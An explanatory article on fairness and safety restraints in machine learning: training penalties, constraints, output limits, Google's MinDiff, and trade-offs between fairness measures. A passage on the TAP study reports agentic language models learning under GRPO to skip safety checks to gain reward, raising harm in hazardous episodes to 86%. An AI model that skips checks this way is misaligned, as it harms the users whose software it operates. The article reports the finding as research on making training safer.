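# Penalty terms and output limits as safeguards against bias and extreme outputs in machine-learning products

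## How a penalty and an output limit work

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples. A developer collects past cases, such as comments that moderators removed or loans that borrowers repaid, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit those cases. The developer then puts the model into a product that filters comments, ranks job candidates, sets prices or writes text. Two recurring problems in such products are bias and extreme outputs. Bias is a pattern across many cases in which members of a protected group fare worse than others. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law or a policy forbids discrimination. An extreme output is a single result bad enough to do harm by itself, such as an absurd price or a dangerous instruction.

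Developers restrain models in two main ways. They add a penalty for the unwanted behaviour to the quantity that training optimises, or they limit what the trained model may output without changing the model itself. Researchers call the first approach in-processing and the second post-processing. A third approach, pre-processing, alters the data before training. Researchers have published more on in-processing than on post-processing. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 341 studies that counted 212 publications on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. Post-processing has the practical advantage that it works on any trained model, including one that the developer bought and cannot retrain.

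### A penalty in the training objective

The training objective is to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the examples. An ordinary objective doesn't account for fairness or safety, so training will use any pattern in the data that lowers the loss.

Comment filters are an example of what can result. They score comments for toxicity, meaning language rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) explains that these models wrongly associate the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the language-model texts that Google's Perspective filter scored as probably toxic, against 0.7%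 of all the texts. One of the paper's authors read a random 50 and judged 32% of them false alarms and another 34% unclear.

The usual measure of this harm is the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the filter flags. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) compares this rate between comments that mention an identity and comments that do not. The gap is the difference between the two rates.

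Now take a toy filter, with invented figures, in which training can adjust only one number: w, the weight that the filter puts on identity words. Suppose the loss is

L(w) = 0.30 + 0.5(w − 0.4)²

and the gap in false positive rates is 0.25w. Left to itself, training settles at w = 0.4, where the loss is lowest, and the gap is 10 percentage points. Setting w to zero would remove the gap but raise the loss to 0.38, since identity words do carry some information about abuse in this example.

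A penalty term changes what counts as best. Training now minimises

L(w) + λ·gap²

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the gap counts against the main task. Putting in the figures gives 0.30 + 0.5(w − 0.4)² + 0.0625λw². At the minimum the slope is zero, so (w − 0.4) + 0.125λw = 0, and therefore w = 0.4/(1 + 0.125λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Weight on identity words w | Gap (points) | Loss L(w) |
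|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.320 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.345 |
| no finite value | 0 | 0 | 0.380 |

These pairs of gap and loss lie on a trade-off curve, which shows the best usefulness attainable at each level of fairness. The curve gets steeper as the gap shrinks. Closing the first 5 points of the gap adds 0.02 to the loss, and closing the last 2.5 points adds 0.035. No finite λ closes the gap completely, because the penalty uses the square of the gap and so pushes w down less and less as w approaches zero. With a penalty of λ·gap, the optimum would be w = 0.4 − 0.25λ, which reaches zero at λ = 1.6. Designers therefore have to choose the penalty's formula as well as λ, and a value of λ chosen for one formula does not carry over to another.

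Penalties in real systems have the same structure but more parts. The lecture notes *Constrained Learning Algorithms* describe a method by Kamishima and colleagues that adds two terms to the loss of a standard statistical classifier, each with its own weight. One term discourages large coefficients, a routine precaution against fitting noise. The other grows with the statistical association between the predictions and the sensitive trait. Another method in the notes trains a second network to guess a person's group from the first network's predictions, and penalizes the first network when the guesses are accurate. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during later training also has this structure.

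### A constraint in place of a price

A penalty discourages a large gap but does not set a limit on it. A constraint does, for example by minimising L(w) subject to a gap of at most 5 points. In the toy filter, that condition means w ≤ 0.2. The loss falls as w rises towards 0.4, so the best permitted value is w = 0.2, with a loss of 0.32. The penalty with λ = 8 produced the same filter.

A Lagrange multiplier connects the two. It is a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts until the constraint holds. Suppose the procedure starts at λ = 0 and, after each round, raises λ by one for every point the gap is above five. The gap starts at 10 points, so λ rises to 5 and the gap drops to about 6.2. Next, λ rises to 6.2 and the gap drops to 5.7, and the values eventually settle at λ = 8 and a gap of 5. If λ overshot, the gap would fall below five points and the same rule would lower λ.

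*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains that if the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, as the toy filter is) and suitable multipliers exist, some penalty weight reproduces the constrained solution. The developer still has to find that weight, and it has no meaning outside its own problem. If the toy filter's loss is measured on a scale ten times larger, λ = 8 leaves a gap of 9.1 points, while a limit of "at most 5 points" still gives a gap of 5.

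Training a large neural network is not a convex problem, so a penalty weight that gives the right solution may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which x must be chosen between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit such as 0.5. The correct answer is x ≈ 0.52. A penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. A weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x well below the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. At a weight of exactly 1, the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives the correct answer.

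Their experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice, at least on small problems. One task required a classifier to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none met the target. When they used the same 20 values as the adjustment speed for a multiplier, 15 met it. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to the target. The comparison somewhat favors the multiplier because, as they acknowledge, a finer search might well have found a penalty weight that worked. But each trial is a full training run, and in another of their examples the search took seven.

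Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable, because loosening one from 5 points to 8 visibly changes a requirement, while lowering λ has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty suits a mere preference or a quantity with no natural threshold. They also acknowledge that multipliers can oscillate and that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Penalties share this last weakness, which is serious for a product.

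The standard method for fairness comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which treats training as a game between two players. One picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and fairness penalties, and the other sets the penalties. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains that in each round the learner solves a classification problem in which some examples weigh more than others, and an "auditor" then raises the weight on the constraints that the resulting classifier violates most. The method produces a random mixture of classifiers, which can reach better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than any single classifier.

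### Fairness measures on one table

"Gap" has so far meant a difference in false positive rates. Other measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The invented counts below describe a filter that scores each comment's chance of being abusive as either 10% or 70% and removes every comment that scores above 50%.

| | Group A: mentions an identity | Group B: does not |
|---|---|---|
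| Removed (score 70%), abusive | 63 | 21 |
| Removed (score 70%), harmless | 27 | 9 |
| Published (score 10%), abusive | 17 | 19 |
| Published (score 10%), harmless | 153 | 171 |
| Total | 260 | 220 |

The filter removes 27 of Group A's 180 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 15%. It removes 9 of Group B's 180 harmless comments, a rate of 5%. The gap is 10 percentage points, the same as in the toy filter without a penalty.

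*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate. Here the favourable outcome is publication, and the rates are 65% (170 of 260) and 86% (190 of 220), so the filter does not achieve parity. Agarwal and colleagues relate the measure to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The filter would also fail this test if it were selecting job applicants, because the lower rate is only 76% of the higher one.

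*Equal opportunity* holds when people who deserve the favourable outcome are wrongly denied it at the same rate in every group. The measure comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). For a comment filter, it means that harmless comments should be wrongly flagged at the same rate in every group. The filter fails this test because its false positive rates differ by 10 points. In lending, the same fraction of people who can repay a loan should get one in every group, as Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* explains. A stricter measure, equalised odds, also requires equal error rates among those who don't deserve the favourable outcome. The filter fails this too, because it catches 79% of the abuse in group A (63 of 80) and 53% in group B (21 of 40).

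*Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of abuse in every group. The filter is perfectly calibrated. Of the comments it scores at 70%, exactly 70% are abusive in both group A (63 of 90) and group B (21 of 30), and its 10% scores are equally accurate. When groups differ in their underlying rates, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once.

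Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons, both illustrated by the table. First, abuse makes up 31% of comments in group A and 18% in group B, so even a perfect filter would publish a different share of each group's comments and violate parity. Second, parity doesn't restrict which comments are published. A filter could choose carefully in group B and at random in group A, and still satisfy parity if it published the same share of comments from each.

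These measures all apply to groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues stress that individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar results, can conflict with all of them. If a group correction treats two people with the same score differently, the group figures may improve while individual fairness gets worse.

### Limits on what the model may output

An output limit is a rule applied after a model makes a prediction. The simplest is clipping, which keeps a number y within a range from l to u by computing min(max(y, l), u). With limits of 5 and 40, a price of 62 becomes 40, a price of 3 becomes 5, and a price of 20 does not change. Clipping uses only the output and the two limits, so it requires no information about the person.

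A threshold turns a score into a decision by removing a comment if its score exceeds t. Raising t spares more harmless comments but lets more abuse through, in both groups. A single threshold needs only the score, but it cannot equalise two groups whose scores have different distributions, except by accident.

Group-specific thresholds can equalise error rates between groups. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose them for any existing score without retraining the model. For equal opportunity, one threshold per group is enough when scores vary smoothly. Equalised odds may also require randomising some decisions, because there may be no pair of fixed thresholds that gives both groups the same false-positive and false-negative rates.

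The filter in the table produces only two scores, so it would have to make some decisions at random even to meet equal opportunity. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%, it would have to publish 60 of the 90 comments it now removes, chosen at random. On average, 18 of those 60 would be harmless and 42 abusive.

Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, offers this method, and its documentation gives an example using hospital readmissions. The tool sets slightly different cut-offs and randomises between them so that the model predicts the same share of true readmissions for men and women. It always predicts readmission for a man with a score of 0.105, but does so 37% of the time for a woman with the same score. The documentation warns that separate rules for each group might count as disparate treatment in US law or direct discrimination in EU law.

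A ranking quota reserves a minimum number of places for a group, such as at least four women in the first ten results. The program fills the places in order of score until the number of places left equals the number of women still needed, then gives those places to the highest-scoring women left. To do this, it needs every candidate's score and group. Finally, blocking withholds an output altogether when a word list or a second model recognises it as forbidden. Blocking therefore depends on how accurately the list or model recognises forbidden outputs, and the comment filter shows that such a recogniser can be biased.

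| Restraint | Needs at the moment of use | Needs the person's group then? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or constraint in training | The model's ordinary inputs | No, though a fairness penalty needs it in the training data |
| Clipping | The output and fixed limits | No |
| Single threshold | The score | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | The score and the group | Yes |
| Quota in a ranking | All candidates' scores and groups | Yes |
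| Blocking | A way to recognise a forbidden output | No |

The choice often depends on the last column, because many companies do not know their users' race and some may not lawfully use it in a decision. Agarwal and colleagues say a main advantage of a constraint in training is that the finished classifier can run without data on a person's group. However, leaving the group out of the inputs does not by itself prevent bias. Hardt and colleagues point to "redundant encodings", which are other data from which a model can reconstruct the trait. For example, a postcode can reveal race.

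### Levelling down

Every gap has two ends, and a formula that contains only the gap does not distinguish between them. Consider the filter in the table before and after a correction:

- Before: it wrongly removes 15% of harmless comments in group A and 5% in group B.
- After: it wrongly removes 15% in group A and 15% in group B.

The gap is zero, but nobody in group A is better off. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the other group, is called levelling down.

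Equalizing the rates by removing more of group B's comments can also add fewer errors than helping group A. To produce the "after" line, the filter removes a random 20 of group B's 190 published comments, on average 18 harmless and 2 abusive, which adds 16 errors overall. The correction that helped group A published 18 more harmless comments but also 42 more abusive ones, which added 24 errors. A developer who asks for equal false positive rates with the fewest total errors will therefore get the first version, which helps no one.

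Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the general problem to this combination of equality and accuracy. Changing a model's least confident decisions reduces accuracy only slightly, so a correction tends to flip such decisions in both groups, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative in the other. They illustrate this mainly with an imagined cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. A developer can first lower the threshold for flagging Black patients and catch more of their cancers. Once further gains would lose too much accuracy, the system can still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

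Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from Fairlearn and from IBM's AI Fairness 360, another widely used toolkit. The corrections raised the worse-off group's figures and lowered the better-off group's. This result was milder than the two-line example because one group gained. They also cite work on computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Reports usually give only the gap between groups, which doesn't show whether each group's results improved or worsened. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum-rate constraint, such as requiring the system to find at least 75% of cancers in each group. Developers can meet this minimum only by improving results for any group below it, though it may leave a gap between groups above the minimum and usually reduces accuracy more.

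### Averages and single bad cases

Bias can be detected only by counting results across many outputs, so one wrongly removed comment is no evidence of it. A penalty on an average addresses bias, but it can miss a single catastrophic output, which is harmful however good the other outputs are.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that gives two answers, each scored for harm, with any score above zero counted as unsafe. One answer scores −10 and the other 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a constraint that average harm be at most zero, even though half its answers are unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". In their experiment, a model met the average constraint while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training under that constraint did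 not make it safer. Their remedy counts safe answers as zero, so that they cannot offset unsafe ones. The average in the example then becomes 2.5, which violates the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same limitation for its own method, which bounds expected cost but gives no guarantee for each individual run.

Rare harms are even harder to control because they have little effect on an average. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that operate software on a user's behalf. The test requests were harmless, but about one episode in ten contained a hidden hazard that caused damage if the model acted without checking. Each check reduced the reward slightly. Models trained with GRPO, a common method that rewards each attempt based on how it compares with others in the same group, learned to skip the check. On one benchmark, the open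 model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31% of hazardous episodes before training and 86% after it. A version with a Lagrange multiplier did no better, causing harm in 91%.

Dong and colleagues tried penalties four and eight times as large, but most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation. Part of the reason is that GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If seven out of eight attempts earn the same reward and one ends in disaster, the disaster's rescaled score is −√7, about −2.65, whether the penalty was 10 or 80. Training also keeps rewarding the shortcut in groups where nothing goes wrong. Their own method, which gives exponentially more weight to the worst attempts, cut harm to zero on that benchmark. On a second benchmark, where the untrained model had caused harm in 92% of hazardous episodes, it cut harm only to 67%.

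Clipping works even in rare cases because it applies to each output separately. It guarantees only that the number it clips stays within the limit. A cap of 40 reduces an erroneous price of 620 to 40, but it doesn't change the prices if a model charges one group 33 and another 30 for the same service.

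## Google's content classifier and a penalty added in training

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at Google used a penalty term to narrow a gap in false positive rates in a working product, which the paper does not name. The product's classifier predicts whether a piece of content breaks a policy, and the company acts against anything that scores above a threshold. Several human raters score each training example between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict their average. Rating is expensive, so raters see only a small fraction of the content.

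The original model was linear, meaning it multiplied each input by a weight and added the results. It wrongly flagged harmless content from one group of users, labeled Group 1 in the paper, at 5.3 times the rate for everyone else. The ratio for Group 2 was 2.18.

Google could not use group-specific thresholds because it did not know the user's demographic group when the model made a decision. Only a small number of users had shared their demographic details. That was enough for the researchers to apply a penalty in training, and they could also use the details in testing, but not as an input to the live model. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, add that privacy policies often rule out group-specific thresholds and that some users later delete the details they gave.

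### Adjusting the gap for difficulty

Some of the raw gap arose because more of the sensitive group's harmless content came close to violating the policy, which made it easier to misclassify. Beutel and colleagues therefore compared error rates among items with similar average ratings, then averaged the results across rating levels. They call this standard conditional equality of opportunity.

For example, suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of clearly harmless items and 10% of borderline but harmless ones, regardless of who posted them. If half of one group's harmless items are borderline, compared with a tenth of everyone else's, the raw error rates are 5.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of 2.9. Adjusted for difficulty, the ratio is 1, because the filter's error rates on equally difficult items are the same for both groups.

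On the adjusted measure, the linear model's ratio was 2.62 for Group 1 and 1.76 for Group 2. The drop from 5.3 to 2.62 came from changing the measure and made no difference to any user. The adjusted measure also depends on fair raters. If raters tended to score a group's harmless content too high, that content would count as difficult, and the adjusted ratio would understate the model's bias. Beutel and colleagues assume that the raters are unbiased and acknowledge that they could not easily check this.

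### The correlation penalty

The new objective adds one term to the ordinary squared error:

Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ·|Corr(f, s)|

Here yᵢ is the raters' average for item i, fᵢ is the model's score, and sᵢ is 1 if the item's user belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The correlation is

Corr(f, s) = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / (n·σ_f·σ_s)

where bars mark averages, σ is a standard deviation and n is the number of items in the sum. (The paper prints the numerator as a product of two separate sums, apparently by mistake, since deviations from an average always add up to zero.)

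The correlation covers only harmless items, those whose average rating falls below the policy threshold. If it covered all items, training would push towards demographic parity and lower the scores of violating content from any group that posted more of it. Restricting it to harmless items directs the penalty at false positives. Each training step computes the correlation on a small batch of these items.

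Because s takes only two values, the formula simplifies to

Corr(f, s) = (m₁ − m₀)·√(p(1 − p)) / σ_f

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of harmless items inside and outside the group, and p is the group's share of the items. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Beutel and colleagues compared this penalty with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the user's group from the classifier's internal representation of an item. Both methods require the same group labels, but adversarial training trains two networks against each other and is unstable. Prost and Beutel report that it made models degenerate so often that product teams became wary of it.

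### What changed for each group

The researchers replaced the linear model with a neural network that had one hidden layer, then added the fairness methods. The table gives the adjusted ratios, where 1 means equal error rates.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 (the paper gives both) |
| Neural network, adversarial training for Group 1 | 1.04 | not given |
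| Neural network, correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network, correlation penalty for both groups | not given | 1.11 |

For Group 1, the better model alone, without any fairness term, accounts for about three-quarters of the total improvement (1.18 of the 1.57 points between 2.62 and 1.05). It also lowered Group 1's own error rate. Adding the correlation penalty nearly closed the remaining gap, with a result within 0.01 of adversarial training's and a more stable training process. A penalty for Group 1 barely helped Group 2, so each group needed its own term.

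Group 2's results are less encouraging. The neural network raised the false positive rate both for Group 2 and for everyone else, and the penalty did not bring Group 2's rate back down. The ratio between the two rates still fell, so the penalty must have levelled down, making the model flag more harmless content from other users, at least an eighth more if the ratio started from 1.25. On these figures, Group 2's users faced more wrongful flags than under the linear model, although their ratio had improved from 1.76 to 1.11. Beutel and colleagues call for future work that improves accuracy for the group rather than only shrinking the gap.

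Outsiders cannot tell how many people this affected. Google left the numbers off the vertical axes of its charts because the data were sensitive, and a ratio of 1.05 could mean error rates of 1.05% and 1% or of 21% and 20%. The paper also omits overall accuracy and recall, the share of violating content that the classifier catches. A penalty that lowers scores on a group's harmless content may also lower scores on its violating content, and the published results don't show whether that happened.

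### Matching whole distributions

Later that year, Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, gave the approach a name, MinDiff, and replaced the correlation with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The objective becomes

L + λ·MMD(X₀, X₁)

where L is the ordinary loss, and X₀ and X₁ are the model's scores for harmless items outside and inside the group. With m scores in X₀ and n in X₁,

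MMD(X₀, X₁) = (1/m²)·Σk(x₀ᵢ, x₀ⱼ) − (2/mn)·Σk(x₀ᵢ, x₁ⱼ) + (1/n²)·Σk(x₁ᵢ, x₁ⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two scores are. The first and last terms are the average similarity within each group, and the middle term is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

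The kernel determines which differences between distributions are measured. *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* explains that a linear kernel distinguishes distributions only by their means, and a second-order polynomial kernel only by their means and variances.

 

A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), covers every such statistic at once. With this kernel and enough data, the MMD reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical, according to both *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021) and *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models* (2022).

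The difference matters because a classifier acts only on scores above its threshold. In the invented groups below, every item is harmless and the threshold is 0.6.

| | Scores of 80% of items | Scores of 20% of items | Mean | Variance | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0% |

The correlation penalty is zero here, although the filter makes all its mistakes in Group A. Prost and colleagues describe that penalty as matching means and variances. With a two-valued group label it matches only means, but matching both would not help here. The MMD with l = 0.1 is about 1.34, so training would keep pushing the two sets of scores together. Identical distributions also give equal false positive rates at every threshold, so a product team can change the threshold later without making the rates unequal again.

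The kernel length l also needs tuning. Prost and colleagues found that values between about 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores, worked well in their test. Accuracy dropped at lower values.

### The census test

That test used Adult, a public dataset of census records on over 40,000 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a penalty, a small neural network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. Prost and colleagues then trained it with a range of penalty weights and averaged the results of 20 runs at each weight.

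They report that the correlation penalty cut the gap from 14 points to 2 while accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. The 65% figure may be a mistake. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a program that predicted this for everyone would be about 75% accurate and have no gap. The text and the caption also disagree about which chart shows accuracy and which shows the gap.

The MMD and correlation penalties performed alike at small weights. At larger weights, MMD brought the gap below 1 point with accuracy still above 83%, while the correlation penalty never brought it below 2 points. On this dataset, making error rates nearly equal therefore reduced accuracy by about one and a half points at most.

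### Later products

Prost and colleagues also applied both penalties to a production classifier that flags undesirable items. They set its threshold to keep recall fixed, so that a model could not lower its false positive rate just by flagging fewer items. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Performance on the main task was roughly unchanged with either penalty. The paper gives no ratio for the classifier without a penalty.

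A ratio of 2.82 is still large for a method designed to make two distributions identical. One likely reason is that false positives are rare. Suppose harmless items score 0.1, except for 1% of one group's and 3% of the other's, which score 0.8 and trigger action. The second group's error rate is three times the first's, yet the MMD with l = 0.1 is only 0.0008. If the shares were 10% and 30%, the ratio would be the same, but the MMD would be 0.08, a hundred times larger. The penalty depends on absolute differences between the distributions, so it does little to reduce a large ratio between two small error rates.

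Google researchers also adapted the approach to recommendations. A recommender ranks items and has no false positives in the usual sense, so Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, measured how often it ranked an item that a user clicked above a relevant item that the user ignored. To collect fair comparisons, they showed two randomly chosen relevant items in random order on a small share of requests. Their penalty was the correlation between the model's margin in favour of the clicked item and that item's group.

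When a pair had one item from a small sensitive subgroup and one from outside it, the production model was 35.6% more accurate if the user clicked the outside item. The penalty cut that gap to 2.6%. Some of the change came from lower accuracy on outside items, which Beutel and colleagues interpret as the model no longer using group differences as a shortcut. The new model also ranked subgroup items above others more often than users' clicks alone would justify. Beutel and colleagues considered this a reasonable trade-off.

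Overall engagement did not noticeably change in most of the live tests. This is weak evidence that the penalty did no harm, because the subgroup made up about 0.2% of all items and changes in its ranking would hardly affect an overall average.

Prost and colleagues report that, in a large production recommender, the correlation penalty reduced the total ranking gap by 60% and MMD achieved a "reduction of 65% from the *Corr* number". Read literally, this means MMD removed 65% of the gap that remained after the correlation penalty, for a total reduction of 86%. If they measured both reductions from the original system, MMD added only 5 percentage points. In online tests, the effect on overall performance was again neutral.

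### The MinDiff library

In November 2020 Google released MinDiff as part of a public library for TensorFlow, its machine-learning toolkit. By then, according to Prost and Beutel, the company had launched improvements to several classifiers that moderate content quality. The evidence about those products comes from Google's own staff, but the library let others test the method.

*Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020) demonstrates the method on a filter for toxic comments. It compares harmless comments that mention Jewish or Muslim people with harmless comments that mention Christians. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the largest gap in false positive rates fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. Misherghi and Greenspan also lowered the decision threshold from 0.45 to 0.40 to keep the overall false positive rate similar, so the result reflects both the retraining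 and the new threshold. They advise having at least 5,000 examples in each comparison set, which are hard to obtain when few users disclose their group. Google's *MinDiff overview* for TensorFlow warns that the method may reduce performance on the original task and leaves the trade-off to the product owner.

Outside researchers found a more basic weakness in MinDiff when they tested it on image classifiers of different sizes (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, 2022). MinDiff narrowed the gap in errors between groups in small models but did almost nothing in models large enough to memorise their training data. Those models make no errors on the training examples, so the penalty has no gap to reduce, and the unequal errors appear only on new images. Stopping training early, or otherwise preventing a perfect fit, restored much of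 the benefit.

Google no longer maintains the library. The last release listed on piwheels' *tensorflow-model-remediation* page is from May 2022. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows that the code last changed in March 2023 and that the repository was archived by September 2025. These records do not show whether Google still uses the penalty in its own classifiers. Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. For example, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) applies it to predictions from large language models.

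## Penalties compared on public datasets

Google's tests on live products left out figures that an outsider would need, including overall accuracy. Public datasets allow fuller comparisons because researchers can train many models on the same records, vary only the fairness method, and publish the accuracy beside every gap between groups. The accuracy lost in narrowing a gap depends heavily on which fairness measure the developer chooses and how small the gap has to be. Part of this loss is mathematically unavoidable, whichever method is used.

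### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a court uses a tool that estimates each defendant's chance of reoffending as either 20% or 80%, and flags everyone rated 80%. In the invented counts below, 60% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 80%), reoffended | 880 | 440 |
| Flagged (score 80%), did not | 220 | 110 |
| Not flagged (score 20%), reoffended | 110 | 220 |
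| Not flagged (score 20%), did not | 440 | 880 |
| Total | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The tool is calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of flagged people and 20% of the others reoffend. But it wrongly flags 33% of the people in group A who do not reoffend (220 of 660) and only 11% of those in group B (110 of 990). It also misses 11% of group A's reoffenders and 33% of group B's.

A short proof shows that the conflict is general. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. If a share p of a group reoffends, the group's average score is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration requires this average to equal p, which gives

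x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Chouldechova (2017) proved a related result for yes-or-no classifiers in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*.

### The accounting identity

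These proofs rule out perfection but do not say how far a model must fall short of it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the amount. For any model whose scores are correct on average across the whole population,

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of everyone else)

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. Each difference's weight is the share of all people who have that outcome or score, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of those people who are in group A. Differences therefore count most where both groups are well represented. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 or 0.

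The proof first splits the covariance between outcome and group by score, which gives the miscalibration plus the covariance between score and group. It then splits the covariance between score and group by outcome, which gives the imbalance plus a remainder. Subtracting the remainder from the original covariance leaves the right-hand side of the identity.

In the court example, the MSE is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Group A makes up 60% of the reoffenders and 40% of everyone else, so the total is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, all of which is imbalance. Among reoffenders, the average score is 73% in group A and 60% in group B. Among the rest, it is 40% and 27%. Each difference of 13.3 points has a weight of 0.12 and contributes 0.016 to the total.

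Now suppose the court equalises the error rates by removing the flags from a random 200 of group A's 1,100 flagged people and flagging a random 200 of group B's 1,100 unflagged people. Both error rates are now 27% in each group, so the imbalance is zero. But a flagged person in group A still has an 80% chance of reoffending, while a flagged person in group B has a 64% chance, so the tool now flags people in group B on weaker evidence. The total has grown from 0.032 to 0.040 because the random changes added 240 errors. A more accurate tool with scores of 10% and 90% would have a total of 0.018.

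Such a correction can still be useful despite the identity, since a court that cared only about equal error rates would have got them. The total has a sign, so two large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out and leave it near zero. The identity also doesn't determine which gap matters most. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) treats that as a choice of values and lets the people concerned assign weights to eight measures.

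A model that predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no can also be calibrated and balanced without being perfectly accurate. Elzayn and Goldin give the example of an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a model whose only information is whether the outcome exceeds one half, so it predicts 0.25 or 0.75. If group membership depends only on that same fact, the model is calibrated and balanced in both groups, even though the groups' outcomes differ and its predictions are imperfect.

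They tested the identity on four public datasets: COMPAS, the Adult census records, German Credit, and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. COMPAS, named after a commercial risk score for defendants, contains records from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. As models received more inputs, accuracy rose and total unfairness fell, close to the predicted line. They then ran nine corrections from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and reduce accuracy, which increased total unfairness. Increasing λ in a direct penalty on imbalance had the same effect.

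### Drawing the trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, researchers train a model at many penalty weights, plot each result's accuracy against its gap, and keep the points that no other point beats on both. A fair comparison of two methods holds either accuracy or the gap fixed, because a method with a smaller gap and lower accuracy may simply have used a larger penalty weight.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared five penalties over ten runs each. The table gives the results for men and women in the Adult census data.

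| Penalty on | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average predictions | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD between internal representations | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Dependence on sex, measured with kernels | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
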